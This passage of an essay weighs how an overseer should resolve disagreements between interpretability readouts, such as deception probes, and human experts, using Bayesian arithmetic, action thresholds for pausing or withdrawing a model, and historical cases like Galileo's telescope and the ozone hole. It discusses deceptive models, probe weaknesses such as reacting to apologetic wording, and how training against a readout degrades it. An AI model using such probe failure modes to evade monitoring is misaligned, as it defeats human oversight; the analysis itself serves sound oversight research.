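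Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that methods can depend on different materials, assumptions or theories without being probabilistically independent. For example, a linear probe and an NLA work in very different ways, but the same misleading feature of an activation could affect both.

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach thinks independence is the wrong test. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He suspected the motion was peculiar to that plant, so he tried other pollens, and they jiggled too. To test whether it was a sign of life, he tried powdered minerals, which also jiggled. These experiments shared most of their equipment and could easily have failed together, yet each added support for the eventual explanation that invisible molecules in the water push the grains about.

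According to Schupbach, each experiment ruled out a rival hypothesis that the earlier ones had not. A new method adds support if we would expect the same result under the favoured hypothesis but a different one under a remaining rival. Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that this account has limits when the methods are theoretical models. A readout run on a real model's activations is closer to one of Brown's experiments, so the account is a reasonable guide here.

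Under Bayes' rule, a second probe that agrees with the first may add no evidence of deception. Suppose a probe flagged a transcript, a specialist cleared it, and the overseer now sees a 10% chance that the model was deceptive. The overseer also sees an 80% chance that the model was honest and the probe reacted to its apologetic wording, and a 10% chance that the model was honest and something else set off the probe. A second probe trained on the same examples would probably react to the apologies too. If it has a 95% chance of flagging the transcript under each of the three explanations, its flag leaves the probability of deception at 10%.

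Now suppose the overseer removes the apologies from the reply, keeps its claims unchanged, and reruns the original probe. The probe has a 10% chance of flagging the edited reply if the apologies caused the first flag, and a 90% chance otherwise. If it flags the edited reply, the probability of deception rises from 10% to 35%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 1%. Rerunning the same probe on an edited reply is therefore far more informative than adding a new probe with the same weakness.

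## When to defer, when to overrule and when to suspend judgment

An overseer who defers adopts the verdict of either the readout or the expert and sets the other aside, instead of using Bayes' rule to weigh them together. There is a respectable argument for deferring, although it sounds crude.

Suppose a readout answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and an expert 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, "yes" and "no" are equally common, and each source is equally accurate on both. In 100 cases, they are both right in 72, both wrong in 2, and disagree in 26. The readout is right in 18 of those 26. An overseer who always follows the readout is right 90% of the time. One who sides with the expert in a quarter of the disagreements, on hunches no better than chance, is right 87.5% of the time. Philosophers call this case for deferring to the more accurate source the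 track-record argument. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes how it extends from human authorities to AI systems.

With the same numbers, the readout is right in 69% of disagreements (18 out of 26), not 90%. Suppose it indicates that a growth is benign and the radiologist calls it malignant. Someone who defers completely to the readout ignores the radiologist's disagreement and puts the chance of cancer at 10%, but the correct figure is 31%. The growth is probably benign either way, but a 31% chance of cancer might justify an operation that a 10% chance would not.

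### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between epistemic peers, people who are equally likely to be right about a question. For example, two friends with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race, and each is sure a different horse won. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own, so both friends should become unsure. Otherwise, one of them could conclude that he was the better judge merely from how often the other disagreed with him, which is absurd.

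People can easily mistake disagreement for error when they evaluate readouts. A specialist who dismisses every flag as a false alarm will have a long list of the probe's errors without having checked any of them. The probe's developer could make an equally worthless list of the specialist's errors by assuming that every flag is correct. A flag on a transcript the specialist has cleared can still count against the probe, as it did when the overseer was unsure of the false positive rate. But that conclusion also relied on deception being rare and on the specialist's known error rates, not on the disagreement alone.

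The philosopher David Christensen, who also defends giving peers' opinions substantial weight, adds an independence requirement, which bars you from using the disputed reasoning to decide how far to trust someone who disagrees with you. The radiologist may discount the readout because the probe did badly on this type of scanner, but not because the growth seems obviously benign.

Some cases are awkward for the equal-weight view. If two friends split a restaurant bill and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45, both should check their sums. But if the other gets $450, which is more than the whole bill, hardly anyone would give that answer equal weight. Bogardus, in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, defends the view but finds both Christensen's and Elga's explanations of such apparent counterexamples inadequate. Extreme cases are less troubling with readouts. When an activation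 oracle mentions hens' eggs in answer to a question about melting ice cubes, anyone can see that it has failed without deciding what the model was thinking.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence the two people are arguing about. If one person judged that evidence correctly and the other didn't, they are not in the same position, however reliable each is in general. Equal weight would also let two people turn unreasonable opinions into reasonable ones just by averaging them. Kelly thinks the right response depends on all the available evidence, including the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, adds that not everyone believes the equal weight view, so anyone who does would have to become less confident in it.

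Kelly's objection helps the radiologist more than the overseer. She can look at the scan again, and if she has read it correctly, she may be entitled to remain confident. An overseer who can't read scans has only the kind of evidence that Christensen's requirement allows, such as each side's track record and whether anyone has tested the probe on similar patients. So the two can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same dispute.

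### Authorities and advisers

Linda Zagzebski holds that when one side is clearly more reliable, its verdict should replace your own reasons instead of being added to them. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis doesn't average it with her own guess. Jennifer Lackey objects that people who have set aside all their own reasons can't notice when an authority goes badly wrong. She would rather treat experts as advisers, whose guidance is evidence to weigh and whose reasons a listener can question.

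Lange thinks the objections to Zagzebski's view are stronger when the authority is an AI system. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself, but a system's output often carries no such warning, and users may assume that the system has already taken into account whatever they know. He thinks people should by default defer to a system that has proven superior, with four exceptions.

| Reason to withhold deference | Example in a dispute over a readout |
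|---|---|
| The question lies outside the system's validated domain | Nobody has tested the probe on this type of scanner |
| The system shows bias or recurring errors | A local test finds many false alarms |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | The radiologist's record is as good as the probe's |
| The user has evidence the system probably did not consider | The patient recently had pneumonia |

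The third exception is relevant to every dispute considered here because each includes an expert who disagrees with the readout. Lange's rule therefore permits deference to the readout only if the expert is clearly less reliable. He also thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities, although some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

It is doubtful that a readout can be an authority or a peer. Some philosophers require an authority to have beliefs and to be able to give reasons. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarizes Hauswald's less demanding view, that AI can be an authority in a functional sense because its users face the same gap in knowledge and the same opacity as they do with human authorities. But a probe has a weaker claim to authority than a chatbot, because nobody can show a probe the record of the pneumonia and ask it to reconsider. In *The Ethics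 and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) doubt that even "peer" fits an AI system, since the usual tests, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, hardly apply to one.

The label we give a readout makes little difference. Elga extends his view to advisers who are better or worse than you, so the answer depends on how reliable you expect each one to be. A readout is evidence, like a thermometer reading, and if that evidence is strong enough, the overseer will reach the same conclusion as they would by deferring. An overseer who defers to a readout is trusting the people who built and tested it, who can answer questions.

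### Opacity and reliability

Neither a radiologist nor an overseer can usually say why a particular pattern of activations should indicate cancer. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) addressed a similar problem in computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to follow. They argue that we can trust the results if the simulation is a reliable process, a position they call computational reliabilism. Signs of reliability include tests against known results and a history of success. Durán later extended the idea to algorithms in general and contrasted it with approaches that justify an output by revealing the algorithm's internal mechanisms.

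Anyone can inspect a linear probe's weights and redo its arithmetic, but this doesn't show that its score tracks malignancy. A good record on biopsied growths would show that. We already trust some people because of their record, such as the nurses who recognized infections in newborns without yet being able to explain how they did it.

Critics reply that a reliable process may still not be enough. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* points out that errors can have serious moral and legal consequences, so the people involved must assess a system's trustworthiness rather than assume it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys worries about rare but terrible mistakes. A face recognition system that nearly always identifies the right suspect may still accuse an innocent person, and its average accuracy does not lessen the harm to that person. Pozzi and colleagues add that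 doctors are accountable to their patients and must explain why they chose a treatment. If the radiologist says that the shadow is left over from pneumonia, the patient can reply that she never had pneumonia, but a score of 0.93 gives her no reason that she could dispute in this way.

Reliability seems to be enough to justify a belief, but when a decision affects people who may object, they also need some way to challenge it. Explaining the score is one way to let them do so, though it may not be the best. Pozzi and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations generated after the fact can create a false sense of justification. A developer whose model a regulator has restricted could ask for the probe's false positive rate in that domain, or demand a rerun with the suspicious wording removed. Both challenges could succeed even if nobody understood the probe.

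### Doctors who disagree with a diagnostic system

Medical ethicists have proposed several rules for such disputes. In a 2020 paper that Pozzi and colleagues discuss, Grote and Berens imagine a dermatologist and an AI system that classify the same skin lesion differently with similar confidence. They write that deferring to the system "would seem like a reasonable choice" because its developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts. That is a reason to prefer the system to a single dermatologist only if those experts' mistakes cancel out.

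Laws and guidelines more often emphasize the human's power to overrule. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse an output. Such provisions don't specify when a person should use this power, and using it can cause serious harm. In 2015, staff at Alton Towers, a British theme park, overrode a roller coaster's computerized safety system, causing a crash that seriously injured five people.

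Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor must get a second opinion from another doctor if the system contradicts her diagnosis. If the system agrees, her diagnosis stands. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a summary of their paper, they warn that doctors may be tempted to look at the system's diagnosis first and construct their own to match. One remedy is a system that responds only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

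Pozzi and colleagues object that the rule accepts agreement too easily, since both sides may be wrong and may reinforce each other's mistake. They argue that someone who doesn't already know which side is right shouldn't demand justification only when the two disagree. But by the figures at the start of this section, the readout and the expert are wrong in only about 3% of the cases where they agree (2 of 74), while even the better of the two is wrong in 31% of the cases where they disagree. An overseer with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the disagreements. The 3% assumes independent errors, however, so the overseer should also check a random sample of the agreements.

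A second opinion can also take too long. Pozzi and colleagues describe a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full course of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor him without treatment. A second doctor might suggest a third plan while the patient waits. The first doctor could instead ask where the disagreement comes from. She may have evidence the system lacks, such as how well the patient looks, or she and the system may weigh the same risks differently. She might then choose a short course of treatment, which neither had suggested.

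They conclude that no standard protocol could cover every such dispute. That may be true of treatment decisions, which involve many options and depend on what the patient values. But the questions of whether a growth is malignant and whether a model lied have definite answers, and an overseer with thousands of transcripts to review needs a standing rule.

### The action threshold

A disagreement about what to do can remain even when everyone accepts the same probability. Let p be the probability that a model was deceptive. Let C_fp be the cost of a false alarm, which means acting against an honest model, and C_fn the cost of a miss, which means failing to act against a deceptive one. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_fp and the expected cost of not acting is p × C_fn. The overseer should act when

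p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp,

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

The threshold is 50% if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and 5% if a miss is 19 times as bad. In their radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues applied the same rule to the probabilities radiologists reported and the follow-up they recommended, to infer how the radiologists weighed the two mistakes. The median radiologist seemed to treat a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which implies a threshold of one third.

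Each possible action has its own threshold. Suppose that an unnecessary check of a model's logs is a hundredth as bad as a needless withdrawal, and a needless pause is a tenth as bad. The table applies thresholds of roughly the size these ratios might produce to the earlier case in which a specialist cleared a transcript that the probe had flagged.

| Probe's false positive rate | Probability of deception | Check the logs (above 1%) | Pause the model (above 5%) | Withdraw it (above 33%) |
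|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | yes | yes | yes |
| 10% | 10% | yes | yes | no |
| 35% | 3% | yes | no | no |

In the middle row, the overseer agrees with the specialist that the model was probably honest but still pauses it. The overseer can do this and still respect her judgment, because she assessed whether the model lied, while the overseer has to decide whether a 10% chance that it did is tolerable.

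C_fn, the penalty for a miss, should include only the harm that the action would prevent. If a pause would prevent only half the damage a deceptive model might do, the overseer should halve C_fn, which raises the threshold.

### Alarms and clearances

In the disputes discussed so far, the readout flagged a problem and the expert dismissed it. When the expert suspects a problem that the readout does not flag, which one to trust depends on a different property of the probe.

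Suppose the specialist judges a transcript deceptive, but the probe does not flag it. With the error rates used earlier, her verdict alone raises the probability of deception from a prior of 5% to 30%. The table shows how the probe's result changes that probability if the probe has a false positive rate of 1%.

| Share of deception the probe catches | Probability of deception after the clearance |
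|---|---|
| 95% | 2% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 30% | 23% |

Changing the false positive rate to 10% would barely affect these figures, because the value of a clearance depends on how rarely the probe misses deceptive transcripts. The false positive rate, which is how often the probe flags honest transcripts, mostly determines the value of an alarm. With a 5% threshold for pausing the model, the overseer could defer to the clearance only in the first row.

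Overseers are much less likely to know how often a probe catches deception than how often it raises false alarms, because confirmed cases of deception are scarce. The cases a probe wrongly clears are also harder to discover than its false alarms, as they are for a radiologist. Overseers therefore need stronger evidence that a readout is reliable when they use it to set aside an expert's concern than when they use it to take a second look at something the expert has dismissed.

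Radiologists seem to trust an AI tool more when it clears a scan than when it flags one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American hospital system as it introduced an AI tool that checks scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the tool 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it found one. This doesn't prove that they trusted clearances too much, because if most scans show no clot, a radiologist who ignored the tool would also agree with most of its clearances.

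Radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's alarms in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the alarms were usually right, or they may have stopped questioning them. Some radiologists rejected half the alarms and others almost none. Agreement rates can't show who was right. To find out, a hospital has to compare the disputed scans with an independent diagnosis.

### How people use advice from machines

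People can rely on a machine too little or too much. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", in which people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some bad ones, became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to give a machine's output too much weight. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment mostly gave the AI's prediction too little weight.

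*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

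One set of experiments in the review used the same design and an equally accurate AI system for two quite different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People could recognize birds, so they could tell when the AI misidentified one. But they were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, and their corrections to the AI's answers made the results worse. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

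Most of these experiments used older systems, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears if you include only the studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not have been the cause.

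Medical trials of language models show a similar gap. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a more recent trial in which AI helped doctors whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but the doctors with AI weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

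These experiments tested AI systems' answers rather than activation readouts, usually on questions with known answers, but they are still relevant to who should have the final say. If the expert is better than the readout at the disputed kind of question, the overseer can show her the score and let her decide. If the readout is better, letting her decide will probably lose some of its advantage in accuracy. Detecting deception by models may be more like detecting fake reviews than identifying birds, since people who see only the text often do little better than chance.

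Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a hospital should divide chest X-rays among the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. When missing a disease does little harm, the AI should handle nearly every case. When it does great harm, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own evidence, many more cases would go to radiologists who see it. Until they do, Agarwal and colleagues recommend that radiologists divide the cases with the AI instead of using its predictions. An overseer could do the same by using a validated readout to decide the cases where it is most reliable and sending the others to an expert who hasn't seen the score.

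### A test that neither side controls

The overseer may not have to choose between the expert and the readout if the disputed claim can be checked directly. Suppose a model produces a proof, a mathematician thinks that one step fails, and a probe indicates that the model represents the proof as correct. If someone translates the proof into a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step without relying on the mathematician's reputation or the probe's accuracy. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original theorem, but that is usually much less work than checking the proof.

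Other disputes have similar tests. A biopsy can settle what a growth is, and an agent's logs can show whether it deleted a file that it claimed to have kept. The test has to be independent of both the readout and the expert, which rules out a second probe trained on the same labels.

How much is such a test worth? Without it, the overseer will choose whichever option has the lower expected cost. A perfect test would remove that cost, so it is worth at most

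the smaller of p × C_fn and (1 − p) × C_fp.

Suppose a false alarm does 10 units of harm and a miss does 100, which puts the threshold for acting at about 9%. A perfect test would prevent 9 units of expected harm if the probability of deception is 10%, 4.7 units if it is 53%, and 3 units if it is 3%. Further tests are most valuable near the threshold because the expected harm from choosing without them is greatest there. Real tests are worth less because they take time and can be wrong.

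An overseer who suspends judgment still has to decide what to do in the meantime, such as whether to keep running a model under investigation or whether to treat a patient with a blood clot. The threshold still applies, but it should be based on the harm a wrong choice could do during the wait rather than the total harm it could do. Pausing a model for a day usually does much less harm than letting a deceptive one run for a day, so even a fairly low probability of deception can justify a pause while someone reads the logs.

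### Persuading outsiders

An overseer may have good reason to believe a readout and still be unable to convince anyone else. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that this will normally be the case. Suppose a readout indicates that an AI system's action will have terrible consequences and that the system intends them, but people who examine the action can't see how it would do harm, even after someone explains it. Redwood Research doubts that the relevant people would then take drastic and expensive steps, such as withdrawing the system, however well supported the method was. It has the same doubt about a deception probe that reacts more strongly when researchers give the model a fake opportunity to escape. To convince them, the evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

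This claim is about whether readouts can persuade people, not whether they are true, and Redwood Research still sees several uses for them. They can help investigators find an input on which the model does something plainly wrong, as long as the investigators don't search so hard that they could find one for any model. They can also help explain bad behaviour, for example by supporting deliberate sabotage over an accident. And if people inside a company believe a readout, they can strengthen their precautions without convincing everyone else.

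One reader replied that interpretability researchers should take the argument as a challenge to explain their results better, so that decision-makers understand what a suspicious probe score means and why it is alarming. Better explanations would probably help, but a track record might help more. Most people who act on a blood test couldn't explain its chemistry, but they trust it because doctors have compared such tests with what later happened to patients. People could come to trust a probe in the same way if its flags repeatedly led investigators to misconduct that anyone could recognize. That would still be behavioural evidence, but about earlier cases rather than the one in dispute. Redwood Research similarly accepts that readings of a model's reasoning could be convincing if they also predicted what the model did.

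Developers might also want to use a readout to correct a model, but training the model to produce the desired readout makes the readout less useful as evidence.

Redwood Research also suggests agreeing on the response before a dispute arises. A developer could sign a contract that obliges it to take certain measures if a specified readout gives a specified result. People who consider deception unlikely should find this easy to accept, because they don't expect to have to take those measures. The parties would have to settle the probe, the threshold and the required local tests before anyone knows whose model will be flagged.

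## Instruments that proved right against experts

People have to decide whether to believe a new instrument before it has a track record. In the four disputes described here, the experts had sensible reasons for their view, but the instrument was right. These cases show what it took to change the experts' minds, but not how often instruments are right in such disputes.

### Galileo's telescope

In March 1610 Galileo announced that he had used a telescope to see four moons circling Jupiter and mountains on our Moon. Most scholars believed that everything in the heavens circled the Earth and that the Moon was perfectly smooth. The telescope had been known for less than two years, and nobody, including Galileo, could fully explain how it worked.

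On 24 and 25 April, Galileo let a group of scholars in Bologna look at Jupiter through his telescope. Giovanni Magini, the university's professor of mathematics, and his assistant Martin Horky were among them, and neither was convinced. Horky wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that the instrument worked wonderfully on Earth but badly on the sky, where single stars appeared double.

Telescopes were easy to test on Earth. When Venetians tried them from the bell tower of St Mark's in August 1609, anyone who doubted that a distant ship was real could wait for it to reach the harbour. Nobody could check Jupiter this way. Horky's objection was about domain shift, since a telescope that works on ships may not work on points of light in a dark sky. Biagioli, in *Replication or Monopoly*, thinks Horky was probably right about the double stars. Early telescopes also produced coloured fringes,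 blurred edges and spurious spots, so someone who looked for only a few minutes could reasonably attribute the moons to the lenses.

The Bologna demonstration failed even though the scholars could see something through the telescope. In a pamphlet attacking Galileo, Horky reported two tiny spots near Jupiter on the first night and four on the second. Galileo's log shows the same arrangements for both nights, so the two men saw the same spots but disagreed about what they were.

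Galileo's best evidence was the way the spots moved. On 7 January he had seen three of them and taken them for ordinary stars. Over the next few nights they changed sides and one disappeared, and by 11 January he had concluded that they were circling Jupiter. His book records more than sixty arrangements over 44 almost consecutive nights. The Roman mathematician Luca Valerio later pointed out that if the telescope created the spots, it should always put them in the same places when pointed at the same planet in the same way. Galileo had to leave Bologna on the third morning to teach, and two nights there were too few to reveal the pattern.

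Other people then had to find the moons with little help from Galileo. He sent telescopes to princes and cardinals but not to astronomers, who might have used them to make the next discovery first. Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant, built his own telescope and saw the moons in May. Kepler saw them in late summer through one that Galileo had meant for the Elector of Cologne. Galileo's secrecy slowed these confirmations but made several of them more convincing, because a fault in his lenses could not explain what people saw through other lenses.

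The Jesuit mathematicians of the Roman College, led by Christoph Clavius, mattered most. They did not share Galileo's belief that the Earth moves, and they used telescopes that Santini had sent or they had made themselves. After several nights of observation in late November, Clavius still wasn't sure the spots were planets. He and his colleagues kept watching, and on 17 December he wrote to Galileo that they were. Biagioli treats this letter as the end of the dispute, nine months after it began, although Jupiter had been too close to the Sun to observe for two of those months.

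The following April, Cardinal Bellarmino asked the Jesuit mathematicians whether the discoveries were well founded or only apparent. According to *Galileo and Bellarmine*, the mathematicians unanimously confirmed the observations, but some of the College's philosophers and theologians disliked what the discoveries implied about Aristotle.

An overseer with one probe score for one transcript is in much the same position as the scholars at Bologna, because the score may be real but have an innocent cause. A series of readings is more persuasive if it changes with the model's situation in a pattern that a reaction to wording or format would not produce.

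### Instruments for flying blind

Early pilots judged whether they were turning by looking at the horizon and by how their bodies felt. This worked well in clear weather, so they had good reason to trust it, but they didn't realize how much their eyes were correcting their other senses. In cloud they couldn't see the horizon, and when the turn indicator, a needle driven by a gyroscope, showed a turn, many pilots who felt sure they were flying straight assumed that it was broken.

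Tests in a rotating chair showed that pilots' sense of turning was at fault when it disagreed with their instruments. In 1926 David Myers, a US Army doctor, had an experienced pilot, William Ocker, close his eyes and then spun him in the chair. Ocker named the direction correctly at first, but when the chair slowed down he felt it turning the other way. He later repeated the test while looking into a box that held a turn indicator and a lamp, and named the direction correctly throughout.

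The cause is in the inner ear, where fluid-filled canals detect rotation. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind and bends tiny sensors. In a steady turn the fluid catches up, usually within about twenty seconds, and the feeling of turning fades. When the turn stops, the fluid keeps moving for a while, which feels like a turn in the opposite direction.

Everyone in the room could see which way the chair was turning, so this evidence did not depend on first trusting the needle. It therefore meets Christensen's independence requirement. It also predicted that pilots would be wrong in long, steady turns without a view of the horizon.

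In September 1929 the pilot James Doolittle, with a hood over his cockpit, took off, flew a short course and landed using only instruments. Instrument training became normal for professional pilots over the next decade, but many amateurs never had any. *180-Degree Turn Experiment* (1954), by Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron of the University of Illinois, measured how long pilots without this training could keep control when they couldn't see outside.

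The researchers recruited 20 pilots aged 19 to 60 who had never flown by instruments. The pilots wore blue goggles, and amber plastic covered the windows, so they could see the instrument panel but not outside. The researchers covered three instruments but left the turn indicator in view. An instructor took over when the aircraft reached a dangerous state, such as a bank steeper than 45 degrees.

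All 20 pilots lost control, after an average of 178 seconds. The quickest took 20 seconds and the slowest eight minutes. Nineteen went into a "graveyard spiral" and one almost stalled. Experience in clear weather gave little protection. According to Flying magazine, one pilot with about 500 hours in the air lasted 124 seconds.

The spiral is dangerous because a pilot's normal reaction makes it worse. The aircraft begins a slight turn, which the pilot doesn't notice or fails to correct, usually because of vertigo. The nose drops and the aircraft speeds up. The pilot pulls back on the controls to slow it down, but in a banked aircraft this tightens the turn, so the nose drops further and the speed increases again.

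The pilots then learned an emergency procedure for getting out of cloud. The main rules were to take their hands off the control yoke and keep the turn needle centred with the rudder. After an average of about two hours of simulated instrument flying, each pilot attempted the whole procedure three times, and 59 of the 60 attempts succeeded. In the failed attempt, the pilot forgot to adjust the engine power and sank to about 100 feet above the ground before the instructor intervened. Two pilots later tried to steady the aircraft by hand, against their training, and made its swings worse.

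There was no separate group of untrained pilots for comparison, but the change from 20 failures in 20 to 59 successes in 60 is too large for a little extra practice to explain easily. The first flights also show that a correct instrument is not enough, because the pilots had a working turn indicator and didn't know how to use it. Bryan and colleagues describe another kind of accident, in which pilots trust the wrong instruments. They follow the airspeed indicator and altimeter, which respond late, and correct for errors that have already passed. Their climbs and dives become more violent until the aircraft breaks up.

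Their own failure persuaded the pilots. The instructor had each of them take off the goggles before he recovered the aircraft, so they could see how steeply they were diving. Afterwards all 20 agreed that every student should experience this before flying cross-country alone. Most pilots never do. AOPA, the American pilots' association whose foundation paid for the study, reports that flight into cloud by untrained pilots was still causing a disproportionate share of deaths in 2014.

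Practice sets built from models with known secrets could do the same for people who read transcripts. If the text contains no clue, a specialist who is sure she can recognize a lie will discover her mistake about as quickly as the pilots did.

### DNA and microscopic hair comparison

For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with hairs from suspects under a microscope and told juries whether they matched. Hairs differ in colour, thickness and pigment arrangement, so an examiner can often rule out a particular person as the source. Establishing that a hair did come from that person is much harder, because different people can have hairs that look the same.

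Mitochondrial DNA provided a way to check examiners' hair comparisons. Laboratories can usually extract it from a hair that has no root. People inherit it from their mothers and share it with maternal relatives, so a match doesn't identify one person, but a clear mismatch rules a person out. In 2002 the FBI scientists Max Houck and Bruce Budowle published a comparison of the two methods. Examiners had linked 80 of the hairs that gave usable DNA to a known person, and the DNA test excluded that person in nine of those cases, or 11%.

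An examiner's match was therefore real evidence, but it fell far short of the near certainty described to some juries. Santae Tribble went to prison for murder in Washington, DC, in 1980 after an FBI examiner matched his hair to one from a stocking mask. He served more than twenty years. In 2012, a laboratory tested 13 hairs from the mask and found that none were his and one came from a dog. *Microscopic Hair Comparison and the Sociology of Science*, published in Contexts, reports that a national review followed a newspaper's account of three wrongful convictions in Washington that had relied heavily on hair evidence. By April 2015, DNA tests had overturned 329 convictions across the United States, 74 of which involved faulty hair evidence.

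The review of FBI testimony on microscopic hair analysis covers nearly 3,000 cases, according to Wisconsin Watch (2017). Its first results appeared in April 2015 in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015). The FBI concluded that its examiners made erroneous statements in at least 90% of the trial transcripts it analysed, and that 26 of 28 examiners had made such errors in testimony or written reports. *DOJ, FBI acknowledge flawed testimony from unit* (2015) reports that examiners overstated matches in the prosecution's favour in more than 95% of 268 trials.

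The review's 90% figure measures how often examiners claimed more than their method could support, not how often their matches were false. Some had told juries that a hair came from the defendant and nobody else, and others had attached a probability to the match without a sound basis. A hair may have been the defendant's even if the examiner exaggerated. The 11% from 2002 is much closer to an error rate for the matches themselves. Exaggeration can still do serious harm, since a jury that hears "match" as "certain" may ignore the evidence on the other side. The Death Penalty Information Center's *FBI acknowledges flawed forensic testimony affected at least 32 death penalty cases* counts nine defendants who have since been executed.

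Experienced examiners did not discover this themselves because, before DNA testing, they had almost no way to find out that a match was wrong. A conviction seemed to confirm the match, but the jury had often convicted partly because of it. The physician who spread typhoid was misled in the same way.

DNA evidence could break this circle because it did not depend on anyone's belief in hair comparison. Scientists can test the method on samples from known people, and a second laboratory can repeat the analysis. Acceptance was still slow. DNA evidence reached American courts in the late 1980s, and mitochondrial testing of hair became routine at the FBI in 2000 (National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, 2015). The FBI took another 15 years to formally acknowledge the problem. Individual exonerations drove the change more than any statistical comparison did, perhaps because people find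 it harder to dismiss an innocent man in prison than an 11% error rate.

An overseer should watch for overstatement from both sides. A specialist who finds no sign of deception in a transcript can say so, but she claims more than her method can establish if she says the model was honest. A developer makes the same mistake by reporting a probe's flag as proof of a lie.

### The ozone hole

In the early 1980s, atmospheric scientists used models to predict that chlorine from industrial gases would thin the ozone layer by about 1% per decade, beginning about 40 kilometres up, where there is little ozone. The predictions were based on careful chemistry, and nobody had a particular reason to look for a sudden loss over Antarctica.

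Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey found a large drop in ozone over Antarctica that experts had not expected. Their instrument at Halley Bay measured the total ozone overhead from the ultraviolet sunlight that reached the ground. Scientists give this total in Dobson units, where 300 units equal a layer of pure ozone three millimetres thick. The October readings had been falling for years, and in 1983 they dropped below 200 for the first time. The three published their results in *Nature* in May 1985.

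NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone worldwide since 1978. In the popular story, NASA missed the ozone hole because its computers discarded any reading too low to be believable. The Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text, tells it roughly this way and asks students what advice they would give the scientists.

Richard McPeters, who worked on the satellite data, denied this in a letter that Pukelsheim (1990) printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. The software flagged readings below 180 units as possible errors but kept them. McPeters blamed the myth on a colleague who had given a wrong answer in a television interview. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the limit also had a technical basis. The software calculated ozone by comparing the satellite's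 measurements with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which ranged from 200 to 650 units. The low readings fell below that range, and the software's results were unreliable far outside it.

Processing ran months late, so NASA's team did not see the October 1983 data until the middle of 1984. They noticed a sudden increase in flags over Antarctica and suspected a fault in the ageing satellite. After ruling that out, they compared its readings with those of a trusted ground station at the South Pole. The satellite showed less than 180 units and the station about 300. The station's figure was wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, but the mismatch made NASA's scientists doubt their own correct readings. Their doubt lasted until the station's data for October 1984 arrived and agreed with the satellite. In December they submitted a summary of their findings for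 a conference the following August.

An earlier attempt to check the readings had also failed. Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellite data could confirm the low readings at Halley Bay. His letter went to a centre that worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that it reached the satellite team. That team could not have answered at the time anyway, because it had not yet processed the data.

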